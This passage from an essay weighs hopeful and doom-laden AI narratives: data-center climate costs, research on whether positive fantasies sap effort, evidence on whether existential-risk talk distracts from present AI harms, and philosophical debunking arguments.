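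Schmidt's bet on AI may be unnecessary. Marcus, in *Eric Schmidt's Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change*, argued that Schmidt was conflating different kinds of AI. Generative AI uses most of the power, while more specialized systems might do more for the climate with less. Marcus quoted the machine learning researcher Thomas Dietterich, who said that large language models "are not the AI we need to address climate change". Marcus also mentioned Schmidt's financial stake in AI, and said that the benefits were still only promises, while harms such as deepfake pornography were already occurring.

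Part of Marcus's argument is now dated. He thought generative AI would do little for the climate because it couldn't reason reliably about river-crossing puzzles, but by January 2026 Axios was reporting that AI did 90 percent of the programming for Anthropic's products. As general systems get better at research, it becomes less clear that specialized ones are the better investment. Still, writing software isn't the same as cutting emissions, and his complaint that a few billionaires shouldn't place such a bet for everyone doesn't depend on how capable the models are.

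Disconnect objected that Schmidt considered only two futures, one in which the world misses its climate goals without AI and one in which it emits more but has AI to help. It said he left out serious climate action without generative AI. A commenter under Marcus's post said the climate is getting worse because people won't act, not because they don't know what to do.

Schmidt had practically conceded this when he said that people weren't organized to meet the goals. Amodei argues that extra intelligence speeds up a task only until something else holds it back, such as laws, habits or governments. He says technology isn't the only thing restricting progress on climate change. If the main obstacle is organization, AI will help mostly by making clean technology so cheap that adopting it takes little organization. That could happen, but it's a narrower hope than Schmidt's.

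Schmidt later co-founded Bolt, a company to supply data centers with land, power and water in West Texas, Blum (2026) reported in *Google ex-CEO Eric Schmidt jumps into the AI data center business*. Bolt plans to start with natural gas, reach one gigawatt and eventually grow to ten, adding wind, solar, batteries and nuclear power along the way. Schmidt spoke of "virtually infinite demand for compute" and of minimizing the effect on the climate. In a March 2026 commentary for Fortune, he urged technology companies to build data centers beside their own power sources, which is what Bolt sells. His argument was based on household electricity bills and the race for AI leadership, and didn't mention the climate. None of this proves that faith in AI led him to choose gas. Gas is plentiful in West Texas, and an investor with no opinion about superintelligence might have chosen it too.

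### What the data centers use

In the same commentary, Schmidt cites a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projection that data centers could use up to 12 percent of US electricity by 2028, more than triple their share in 2024. But construction may not keep up. He also cites an analysis of nearly 800 large projects, which found that up to half of the capacity due in 2026 would probably be late.

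Altman says an average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 watt-hours, about what an oven uses in a little over a second. At that rate, a billion queries a day would use about 124,000 megawatt-hours a year. Cleanview's *Google Is Considering Natural Gas Without Carbon Capture* reports that Google's data centers used 30.8 million megawatt-hours in 2024, roughly double their use four years earlier. Those data centers do much more than answer chatbot queries, so the comparison is loose, but it shows that the energy used by one query is a poor guide to the total.

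Google's recent projects suggest that a company can pursue clean power and gas at once. Cleanview reports that Google has signed contracts for more than 22 gigawatts of clean energy. It also reports that Crusoe, Google's partner on a Texas campus, applied in January 2026 to build a 933-megawatt gas plant there that would lack carbon capture and could emit up to 4.5 million tons of carbon dioxide a year. Google said it hadn't signed an agreement to buy the plant's power. In June, Google and its partner Intersect launched another complex, which will combine wind, solar, storage and gas, according to *Google Launches 1-GW-Plus Co-Located Data Center and Generation Complex in Texas Panhandle* (Patel, 2026).

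A more extravagant answer to the power problem is to put data centers in space. *Data Centers in Space!?* (2026), an episode of Emily Bender and Alex Hanna's podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, goes through a February 2026 press release in which SpaceX conceded that data centers on Earth can't meet AI's demand without "imposing hardship on communities and the environment". SpaceX proposed a million satellites instead, as part of a plan to "make a sentient sun". Guest Adam Becker objected that a vacuum insulates, so the satellites would need enormous radiators to shed their heat. He also said that Elon Musk uses "fake deadlines" to justify the damage he does along the way. Becker is guessing at Musk's motives, but the press release fits the pattern critics describe, since SpaceX treats the harm done by data centers as a reason to build far more of them in space.

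### Do happy fantasies sap effort?

The psychologist Gabriele Oettingen has studied whether pleasant thoughts about the future help people achieve what they want. She distinguishes expectations, which are judgments about how likely something is, from fantasies, in which people imagine enjoying it. In *Expectation, Fantasy, and Weight Loss* (1991), she and Thomas Wadden followed 25 obese women through a weight-loss program. Women who expected to succeed lost more weight, but those with rosier fantasies about being slim lost less. Oettingen and Doris Mayer later found the same pattern among German graduates looking for work. Those who often daydreamed about a good job sent out fewer applications and received fewer offers.

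These were correlations, and people who already found effort hard may have daydreamed more. Heather Kappes and Oettingen therefore ran four experiments in which they assigned people different kinds of fantasy (*Positive Fantasies about Idealized Futures Sap Energy*, 2011). Positive fantasies left participants with less energy than negative, neutral or doubtful ones, by physiological and behavioral measures. One explanation is that people who imagine success relax as though they had achieved it.

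The experiments closest to AI utopias concerned charity. Kappes, Eesha Sharma and Oettingen, in *Positive Fantasies Dampen Charitable Giving When Many Resources Are Demanded* (2013), had people imagine a crisis happily resolved and then asked them to help with it. The fantasy made them less willing to give when the request was large, but not when it was small. If this carries over to AI, a reader of Amodei's pages on disease might still sign a petition about malaria but hesitate over a big donation. Researchers could test this with his essay. They should use a large sample and a different laboratory, since all this work comes from Oettingen and her collaborators and some of the groups were small.

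Oettingen found that people try harder when they imagine the future they want and then the obstacles in their way, provided they expect to succeed. Amodei discusses many obstacles, including corruption, slow clinical trials and people who refuse new treatments. Altman discusses far fewer, so on Oettingen's theory his essay should relax readers more than Amodei's.

### Faith in technology and the climate

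Experiments on climate change have tested the alleged excuse more directly. In *Affirming Belief in Scientific Progress Reduces Environmentally Friendly Behaviour* (2014), Marijn Meijers and Bastiaan Rutjens had some participants read that science was progressing fast enough to control environmental problems soon, while others read that it wasn't. The first group was less inclined to behave in environmentally friendly ways. Meijers and Rutjens thought this was because faith in progress made the world seem more orderly.

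That explanation draws on the theory of compensatory control, which is based partly on a well-known experiment in which people reminded of their lack of control became readier to believe in a controlling God. Suzanne Hoogeveen and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment in the United States and the Netherlands and didn't find the effect. Faith in science may still reduce people's efforts, but perhaps for some other reason.

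Studies of particular technologies have found different effects. Victoria Campbell-Arvai and colleagues (2017) told some of 984 American adults about ways of removing carbon dioxide from the air. Learning about certain methods made climate change seem less threatening, which lowered support for cutting emissions, especially among conservatives. But in an experiment with more than 650 participants, Christine Merk and colleagues (2016) found that people who were told about spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet did more to cut emissions than those who hadn't heard of it. The data suggested that the idea had alarmed them.

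Perhaps a technology weakens people's efforts only when it sounds like a cure. Spraying the stratosphere sounds like another danger, but Altman makes superintelligence sound mostly like a cure. A version of his essay that gave the risks equal space might affect the same readers differently.

### What the optimists ask of people

Amodei anticipated much of this criticism. He says he usually avoids talking about AI's benefits because it can sound like propaganda or an attempt to distract from the downsides, and he dislikes leaders who talk like prophets of salvation. He wrote the essay anyway because he thinks that "fear is one kind of motivator, but it's not enough", and that people also need something to fight for.

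He does acknowledge that people have duties. He says it would be a "terrible moral failure" if AI enriched rich countries and did little for poor ones, and he sees no strong reason to think AI will favor democracy or peace by itself. His predictions can also guide present spending. If better research soon produces many more candidate drugs, clinical trials will become a bottleneck, so a government that believed him would have reason to improve its trial system now.

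His position has some tension, though. He focuses on risks partly because he expects market forces to deliver many of the benefits anyway, which implies that most people need to do little to bring those benefits about. This applies best to his predictions about medicine. For poverty and democracy, he insists that success depends on what people do. Altman asks for less. He wants the industry to solve alignment and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available, and he wants the world to start discussing limits on its use. Ordinary readers could agree with all of this without changing anything they do.

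### Reasons to hurry

People who fear AI doom usually want AI companies to slow down or stop, but people who expect utopia can argue that every year of delay means more deaths, because powerful AI would end most disease. Amodei doesn't use this argument against safety work, and he calls the risks the only thing standing between humanity and a fundamentally positive future. But he wants a coalition of democracies to scale up quickly and keep advanced chips from its rivals. Schmidt also cites competition with China as part of his case for Bolt.

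The same hope can be a reason for caution. If a good future would last for centuries, reaching it five years late is a much smaller loss than never reaching it because of haste. This argument is more persuasive for humanity as a whole than for someone old or ill, who may die during those five years.

The two outlooks can also cause different kinds of harm if they are wrong. If a ban proves unnecessary, people will have gone without whatever medicines and wealth AI would have brought. If the benefits don't arrive, the people who built for them will have spent money and emitted carbon, and workers may have lost jobs on the promise of new policies that nobody can afford.

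## Does attention to AI doom take attention from present harms?

Frightening forecasts about AI might take attention, money and legislative time away from addressing the harms AI already causes, whereas hopeful ones can give people a reason to put off other work.

### Who calls it a distraction

In June 2023, shortly after the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement about extinction, the journal *Nature* ran an editorial headed *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. The editors said that talk of doomsday encourages countries to race each other to build AI, which brings companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. They also said it lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion, leaving less room for other people who know about AI's risks.

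In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender list harms that AI already causes, including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft through management software. They say corporate laboratories publish pseudoscientific reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios", and they ask policymakers to rely on peer-reviewed research about the people AI already hurts. The magazine titled the article "Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction" in print.

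Joy Buolamwini, who is Black, became known for showing that facial detection software failed to find her face until she put on a white mask. She told IEEE Spectrum (2024) that the existential risk she worries about is being "excoded", her word for being harmed by AI systems. She included autonomous weapons and systems that kill people slowly by keeping them from health care, housing and work. In 2023 she argued that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones diverts resources and legislators' attention. Her use of "existential" is a useful corrective because people often contrast extinction with "bias" as if bias could not kill people.

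Some critics think attention to AI doom also takes attention from problems unrelated to AI. *AI and the falling sky* (Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, 2024) calls for comparing AI doom with other dangers to humanity, such as nuclear weapons and drug-resistant microbes. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, adds climate change, pandemics and migration crises. The accusation also has supporters inside the AI industry. Blaise Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google, and Nick Clegg made a similar complaint about speculative predictions when he was Meta's president of global affairs.

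All of these are claims about cause and effect. If talk of doom distracts from facial recognition, then facial recognition would have received more attention had fewer people talked about doom. Counting articles about each subject can't show whether that's true. Coverage of both could have risen because ChatGPT made people curious about AI, even if the articles about doom kept coverage of facial recognition from rising further. Or the articles about doom could have replaced articles about an unrelated subject, such as real estate, and taken no attention from facial recognition.

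### The argument in premises

The most careful reconstruction of the claim comes from seven scholars, mostly philosophers, who think it largely fails. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, collected versions of it from newspapers, blogs and interviews and turned them into an argument with two premises:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has these effects:
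   - Hype about AI and investment in it increase.
   - Technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while calling for self-regulation.
   - AI companies frame public discussion around future risks.
   - Political leaders focus their legislative proposals on possible future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the harms AI causes today.

If both premises are true, it follows that such talk distracts. Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 open letter asking laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. He therefore has a professional interest in the answer, which is a good reason to check the group's evidence but not to ignore it.

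They accept that investment rose. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, according to the 2024 AI Index Report. But they see no evidence that fear of extinction caused this, and they think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the fear. In at least one case on the other side, Yudkowsky's ideas helped bring DeepMind its first major investor. But that investment was small and came in 2010, so it is weak evidence about the source of the $25.2 billion.

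Swoboda and colleagues also accept that AI executives are prominent in policy discussions, but so were tobacco and energy executives, who usually played down the dangers of their products. They conclude that executives are listened to because they already have power and money. They grant that lobbying for self-regulation could distract from current harms, but companies in many industries lobby for it when nobody is predicting extinction.

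Their evidence about how companies frame the discussion is weaker. They mention that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called biased and historically inaccurate images from the company's Gemini system "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. They also cite whistleblowers who accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators to risks. From this they infer that companies would rather suppress discussion of every kind of harm than use one kind to hide another. But Pichai was responding to a public embarrassment, and a company that apologizes for a bad product can still talk to senators about superintelligence to distract them from present harms.

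People who doubt that AI doom distracts politicians from present harms point to California. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic harm from the largest models. He said the bill could burden the state's AI companies and that it overlooked smaller, specialized systems that might be just as disruptive. They also cite President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which covered bias, fraud, disinformation and the loss of jobs. Donald Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office in January 2025, as part of a general retreat from regulating AI.

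Against the second premise, they say that one topic can gain attention and resources without another losing them. But they concede some trade-offs. For example, someone worried about bias might spend money on cleaning up a system's training data, and someone worried about extinction might think this money wasted.

This is a good answer to *Nature*, but the reconstruction leaves out a simpler way for one topic to displace another. Richards and colleagues argue that people and institutions have limited attention and that people take cues from each other about where to direct it, so public discussion tends to concentrate on a few subjects. If that is right, talk of doom could distract people from present harms even if it attracted no investors and no executive ever mentioned it. Most of Swoboda and colleagues' objections don't apply to this version. Their remark about zero-sum attention does,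 but we need evidence to know whether it's true here.

### Three experiments with headlines

The best direct evidence comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in all. They recruited 3,000 Americans on February 1, 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons on May 21, and 4,800 Americans on June 13. Nobody took part in more than one experiment. They registered 69 hypotheses in advance, including the one about distraction.

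Each study had four groups. One read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about immediate harms, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. To keep the writing consistent, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times. Participants then rated what AI could cause. In the later studies, they also rated how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how much each would matter if it happened.

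The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 in Study 3. On a ten-point version of the question in Study 3, the rise was 0.31, but the statistical evidence was weaker. If the headlines had had no effect, the studies could not have tested whether attention to extinction distracts people from present harms.

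If reading about extinction distracts people, their ratings of immediate harms should fall. The table gives the effects that the article reports.

| Study | What participants rated about immediate harms | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| 2 | Their impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| 2 | Their likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 | 0.37 |
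| 3 | AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| 3 | AI's capability to cause them (1 to 10) | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| 3 | Their impact (1 to 10) | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| 3 | Their likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.07 | 0.71 |

P is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Anyone who tests dozens of hypotheses will get some low P values by luck, and the adjustment allows for this. Six of the seven effects are positive, so if anything, reading about extinction made people slightly more concerned about immediate harms, but only the effect in Study 1 is clearly more than chance.

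The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, which narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. Critics could fairly take this as a hint of distraction, since people who have just read about the end of humanity might think biased software matters less. But Study 3 didn't replicate the result. A rough calculation from its published figures puts the true effect between a fall of 0.18 and a rise of 0.40, which rules out a fall as large as the one in Study 2. However, Study 3 wasn't an exact repetition, because it had no British participants. A simple average of the two estimates is still a fall of about 0.15 points out of ten. The experiments therefore rule out a large effect on this measure more convincingly than a small one.

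Participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely. But they rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd given that existential harm would mean human extinction. Perhaps they gave high ratings to anything that sounded bad, or found extinction too abstract to judge on a ten-point scale. Either way, the scale may be poor at detecting a change in priorities.

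The study's design also limits what it can show. Participants read five headlines once, and a person who reads about extinction every week for three years might react differently. In the questions reported in the table, participants didn't have to choose between dangers, so they could rate every one as serious. Hoes and Gilardi collected their data in the first half of 2024, so the results can't show how people respond after the incidents and public warnings of 2026. Hoes drew a modest conclusion when the University of Zurich announced the study, saying that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

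Some of the other measures would be more relevant to the charge of escapism. In the earlier studies, Hoes and Gilardi asked participants to rank the risks, to support and sign a petition for responsible AI development, and to rate the importance of other issues facing society. Signing a petition is at least a small action, and the question about other issues would help show whether reading about AI doom makes people care less about problems such as poverty. The main article lists these outcomes without reporting their results. Its title is therefore accurate about AI's immediate harms, but the article doesn't show that people who read about AI doom stay as concerned about other issues.

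The result probably doesn't come from a bias in favor of existential risk concerns. On social media, Hoes described existential risk as "sci-fi doom". *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a LessWrong post that welcomes the result, objects to the phrase but points out that it suggests a bias against the existential side. The post goes too far, though, in concluding from the result that the distraction claim "simply is not true", because the claim was never only about survey respondents.

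### Is there a finite pool of worry?

Much of this argument assumes that people have a limited capacity to worry, so a new fear pushes out an old one. Psychologists call this the "finite pool of worry", an idea usually credited to Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer in 1991. Elke Weber applied it to climate change. It seemed to explain, for instance, why Americans became less concerned about the climate during the recession that followed the 2008 financial crisis.

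The pandemic of 2020 was a much harder test. It frightened almost everyone at once, so if worry is finite, people should have worried less about the climate. *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions* (Darrick Evensen and colleagues, 2021) compared surveys of British people from before and during the pandemic, and found little sign that they did. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention hypotheses* (Matthew Sisco and colleagues, 2023) separated worry from attention, and found that attention to climate change fell as attention to the virus rose, but worry about climate change did not fall.

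These results agree with those of Hoes and Gilardi, whose participants also became more concerned about one danger without becoming less concerned about another. But they also suggest a better version of the critics' claim, which is that people can stay just as worried about a present harm, such as facial recognition, but stop reading about it because their time is limited. A rating scale wouldn't register that change, but a record of what people read, watched or talked about would.

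The public may not pay much attention to AI. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), which is about how to mobilize the public over AI risk, reports that much research finds the public broadly in favor of strong regulation, but that AI ranks low when people compare it with other public issues. AI doom is only part of that subject, so it probably isn't pushing poverty or health care out of ordinary people's minds. But when the public isn't following an issue closely, officials, companies and experts have more influence over it, so it could still matter a good deal if they are distracted.

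### The attention of governments

Richards and colleagues make their best case here. Governments pass a limited number of laws each year, academics have limited time, and funders have to choose what to support. Rules designed for superintelligence might also get in the way of rules for present harms. Their example is restricting the open release of AI models, which makes sense to someone who fears an uncontrollable system but could make AI less transparent and help a few companies monopolize it. They also imagine questionnaires about extinction taking researchers' time away from more pressing questions.

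The obvious example is the AI Safety Summit that Britain held in November 2023, where three of the four roundtables about risks dealt with subjects connected to existential risk, and the fourth had to cover democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness and equality. The organizers said they weren't trying to minimize those concerns, but thought existing international processes and national institutions could handle them better. That is a reasonable division of labor for a meeting about global dangers, but it works only if someone does address those concerns elsewhere.

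In *Mapping the individual, social and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, Andrés Domínguez Hernández and colleagues (2024) describe a "visibility gap" between the harms researchers have documented and the agendas of prominent AI governance efforts, such as the British AI summit and the G7's Hiroshima process. They say these efforts overemphasized technical safety and catastrophe. They sort the neglected harms, which range from discriminatory output to the exploitation of workers and natural resources, into 14 categories.

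*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) presents this account alongside Hoes and Gilardi's experiments. The two are compatible, since officials can leave a problem off an agenda while the public still worries about it. But the omission alone doesn't show that attention to catastrophe caused it. Governments often have other reasons to avoid discussing who labels the data or who supplies the water, and they avoided such questions in other industries long before anyone worried about superintelligence.

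When France hosted a later summit in February 2025, the organizers gave much more room to jobs, culture and AI in the public interest. This time people concerned about catastrophe felt squeezed out, and Dario Amodei called the meeting a missed opportunity. Catastrophe and present harms do seem to compete for space on a summit's agenda, but organizers who want to discuss present harms evidently can.

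The fullest early evidence on less formal kinds of attention is Erich Grunewald's 2023 review, which Swoboda and colleagues rely on. Grunewald examined what happened to attention to present harms after talk of extinction surged that spring. Search interest in algorithmic bias and AI ethics rose. Several prominent critics of AI companies, including Bender, gained Twitter followers faster than before. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave Buolamwini's organization, the Algorithmic Justice League, $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three years.

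Grunewald also tried to separate the effect of interest in extinction from that of interest in AI generally, using a simple statistical model of Google searches. Most of the estimated effects were close to zero. When searches for existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of their typical variation), searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by about 0.3 and searches for copyright fell by about 0.3. Both results hold only if no hidden event affected both topics at once, which Grunewald acknowledged is unlikely. The search term "copyright" also covers many subjects besides AI.

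These indicators are evidence against the fear that attention to extinction would quickly deprive work on present harms of money and readers. They are weaker evidence against the claim that this work would have grown even more without it. Foundations take months to make a grant, so an award in August 2023 may reflect a decision from before the surge. Later funding doesn't suggest a collapse either. In October 2025, ten American foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, announced Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million program for work on jobs, democracy, education and similar concerns. A better test of whether attention to AI doom reduced funding for present harms would compare the same funders' grants and rejected applications over many years.

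Researchers don't seem to have abandoned present concerns either. In a survey described in RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, only 3 percent of AI researchers said they were most worried about an out-of-control AI that threatens human existence. More chose malicious use (11 percent), misuse (10), misinformation (9) or jobs (7). The 3 percent counts only those who put extinction first, so the others don't necessarily dismiss it. In an earlier survey that Hoes and Gilardi cite, the median machine learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction if AI reached human-level intelligence. Someone can accept that estimate and still worry more about misinformation. But if extinction had captured the field's attention, more than 3 percent of researchers should have named it as their main worry.

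### Laws in California and Brussels

Laws are better evidence of priorities than opinions are, because someone had to spend time writing them, but they are also easy to misread. A legislature that passes one law about deepfakes might have passed three if it hadn't been debating superintelligence. One that passes none may have been persuaded by companies that didn't want a law, rather than distracted by superintelligence.

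In 2025 American lawmakers acted on both kinds of risk. Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. That autumn California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53, which requires developers of the most powerful models to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. Two weeks later he signed SB 243, which sets rules for companion chatbots, partly to protect children and users at risk of suicide. The same day, he vetoed a bill that would have restricted employers' use of automated systems to discipline and fire workers.

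Newsom's veto is weak evidence that concern about catastrophe distracted him from present harms. He objected that the bill was too broad, and he signed SB 243 as well as SB 53. California's 2026 laws on auditing AI and on firing workers by AI alone make such distraction even harder to believe, at least in that state. If attention to catastrophe had displaced attention to workers, the state would probably not have taken up protection against automated firing after passing a law about catastrophe. The auditing law is more ambiguous evidence, because an auditor can look for discrimination or for dangerous capabilities, and people worried about either may support the same bill.

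Neither law is evidence that fear of extinction helped. Unions had their own reasons for wanting limits on automated management, unrelated to extinction. To find out whether attention to doom helps or hurts efforts against present harms, researchers could compare American states where legislators took up a bill on catastrophic risk with similar states where they didn't, looking at what happened to bills on hiring, surveillance and deepfakes. They could also check hearing schedules and how legislative staff spent their time, since a bill can fail because nobody had time to work on it.

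Events in the European Union seem to support the critics more. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by the National Law Review in July 2026, reported that the EU had postponed the AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Those duties deal largely with present harms and include much of the protection that Buolamwini would care about, because the high-risk category includes systems that screen job applicants, assess people's credit or help the police. The Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models, which are closer to the concerns of AI safety because they include managing large-scale "systemic" risks, had already begun to apply in August 2025.

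The order of events fits the distraction claim, but the reasons officials gave do not. When the European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it said that the technical standards companies needed weren't ready, and presented the change as part of a wider effort to simplify rules and help European businesses compete. Legislators could have supported the delay on those grounds whatever they thought about superintelligence. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had quoted the Center for AI Safety's sentence in a speech in September 2023, so the idea had reached the top of the EU, but that isn't evidence that it contributed to employers getting more time two years later.

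From December 2026, the same amending law also bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. The ban followed anger in early 2026 over sexualized images of real people that users had made with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Lawmakers added this protection against a present harm to a law meant to lighten regulation. They seem to have responded to a scandal with identifiable victims, and apparently neither talk of extinction nor the wish for simpler rules stopped them.

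In these cases, the visible obstacle to action on present harms is the fear of burdening industry, which figured in Newsom's veto of SB 1047, the revocation of Biden's order and the European delay. The same fear also hinders rules against catastrophe, so it has set back people on both sides of the argument about distraction.

### Rivals or allies?

Some people in AI safety think that concern about AI doom draws attention to present harms rather than away from them. They compare the distraction claim to saying that concern about police incompetence distracts from police corruption. A newspaper whose readers like stories about bad policing will probably print more stories about both, and drop something unrelated. Likewise, people who start to distrust AI companies because they fear extinction may become more willing to hear about discrimination. Richards and colleagues allow that talk of rogue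 superintelligence at least draws policymakers' attention to the safety of AI, although they fear it may backfire.

A skeptic replied that the comparison assumes what is in dispute. To someone who thinks AI doom is fantasy, the situation is more like campaigning against police corruption and finding that every interviewer wants to ask about officers possessed by demons. The campaigner could reasonably call the demons a distraction even if interviews about the police became more frequent, because each one would spend less time on corruption. This seems right about interviews and perhaps about summits, where time is fixed. It is less convincing about legislation and public concern, where the evidence that AI doom displaces present harms is weak.

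The two sides may also quarrel because they are competing for influence. When governments act on extinction risk, they give standing to the people who warned about it, who may then have more influence over other AI issues. If those people care less about discrimination than Buolamwini does, work on discrimination could suffer even if nobody has less time or money for AI as a whole. This may be behind *Nature*'s complaint about a narrow group of technologists. Competition for influence can't fully explain the quarrel, because many people care about both problems. Researchers could test this explanation by looking at who sits on advisory bodies and which problems those bodies take up, but not by running an experiment with headlines.

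Concern about present harms may be growing even among people known for worrying about extinction. *From Paperclips to Bombs* finds that discussion of AI risk on LessWrong shifted toward more tangible risks after the release of ChatGPT, and again, to a lesser extent, after GPT-4. Most posters wrote about the full range of risks, so the change didn't come from one camp replacing another. Tangible risks aren't always present harms (a bomb made with an AI's help is tangible but hasn't necessarily happened), but we would expect the opposite shift if distant catastrophe steadily absorbed the attention of anyone who thinks about it.

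### Money for other causes

The distraction claim is strongest when people deliberately divide a fixed budget. Effective altruists compare causes before committing their money and careers, so if they decide that AI deserves more, other causes must get less. Jecker and colleagues note that the philosopher William MacAskill, a leading figure in the movement, has conceded that concern for the distant future can direct resources away from problems such as global poverty. They also quote the philosopher Amia Srinivasan, who asked, "why invest in anti-malarial nets when there's a robot apocalypse to halt?"

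AI risk has drawn some attention away from present harms. In 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would put its proactive effort into helping people work on the transition to AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016 but had also done a good deal to promote work on other causes. Its older material, including advice about global health, is still online, but working on AI leaves its staff less time to persuade people to work on problems such as malaria.

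This is real displacement, and unlike most of the other evidence, it concerns present problems outside AI. But it applies only to organizations that choose between causes in this way, and doesn't show that voters or governments do the same. The people at 80,000 Hours wouldn't agree that they were distracted, since they considered the trade-off and decided that AI mattered more.

If people working to reduce AI risk are wrong, it is because they have misjudged the risk or how much their work can reduce it. Price and Connelly (2023) made a related criticism of the *Nature* editorial in *Nature and the Machines*, arguing that an influential journal shouldn't tell people to stop discussing a possible catastrophe without considering the consequences of being mistaken. Richards and colleagues do address the odds, comparing extinction by rogue AI to an asteroid strike, which is terrible but so unlikely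 that society sensibly spends little on preventing it. On that estimate, moving a lot of money from malaria to AI would be a serious mistake. Someone who puts the risk at 10 percent within a few decades would be more likely to worry about how little money has moved.

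## Does a comforting motive count against a belief?

How much money and attention AI doom deserves depends partly on how likely it is. Some critics, including the Velcro City blogger, try to settle the likelihood by examining the people who believe in AI doom rather than the technology. This is usually a mistake, but the approach has a better version.

### Ezekiel Bulver's discovery

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging whether a claim is true by its origin. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Daydreams are an unreliable source of chemical theories, but the carbon atoms in benzene do form a ring.

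C. S. Lewis called the related habit of assuming that opponents are wrong and explaining how they got that way "Bulverism". He first used the word in a magazine piece in March 1941 and read a longer version to the Socratic Club in 1944, according to a reader's comment under A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017). His imaginary Ezekiel Bulver, aged five, hears his father argue, correctly, that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother answers, "Oh you say that because you are a man." Bulver concludes that he never needs to refute anybody. In a passage that Futility Closet (2023) reprints, Lewis says you must "show that a man is wrong before you start explaining why".

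A Bulverist about AI might say, "You only think it will kill everyone because that makes your job important." The job may well feel important, but the remark gives no evidence about AI. The Deep Dish is by someone who no longer fears AI doom and is embarrassed when fellow skeptics rely on such "Bulverisms", for example by saying that technologists have reinvented religion. It argues instead that language models can't want anything because they have nothing at stake, and that a mind able to create new explanations would also arrive at good moral ones. Both arguments are disputable, but they are about machines, and people can compare the first with how newer systems behave.

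Lewis overstates his case. In his example, he does his accounts and concludes that he has a large bank balance. He says people can find out whether this is wishful thinking only by checking the arithmetic, not by studying his psychology. That is good advice for anyone who can see the accounts. But a lender who can't see them, and who knows that Lewis always overestimates his savings, has good reason to discount what he says. Most people who read about AI doom are in the lender's position. They can't check the technical arguments very well, so they have to decide how far to trust the people who make them.

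### When the origin of a belief matters

Philosophers have used debunking arguments to work out when learning a belief's origin should weaken it. Korman (2019), in *Debunking arguments*, imagines someone who believes a book about events on a distant planet, then learns that its author wrote it as fiction and had no information about any such planet. Korman and Locke, in *An Explanationist Account of Genealogical Defeat*, use "genealogical defeat" for cases where learning a belief's origins makes it irrational to keep. Plunkett, Buchak and Lombrozo, in *When and why people think beliefs are "debunked" by scientific explanations*, give the example of a virus that makes its hosts believe sunlight is extremely dangerous. People who discover they have the virus learn that they would believe this whether or not it was true, so their belief is no evidence about whether sunlight is dangerous.

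It doesn't show that sunlight is safe, either. Korman stresses that a debunking argument can't show by itself that a belief is false. It removes a reason for the belief without supplying a reason against it. So a critic who completely debunked the warnings about AI would return us to whatever we thought before anyone warned us, and that might not have been that the danger is negligible.

The critic also needs the right test. One tempting rule is that a belief is in trouble unless the fact believed helped to cause it. An AI catastrophe in 2035 can't have caused anybody's fear in 2026, so fear of AI would fail, but so would every weather forecast. Bourget and Mendelovici (2023), in *Debunking Debunking*, propose a rule that avoids this problem. If *J* is someone's justification for believing *P*, they say, it is debunked when the person learns that *J* is no more likely if *P* is true than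 if *P* is false. It survives as long as

p(*J* given *P*) > p(*J* given not-*P*).

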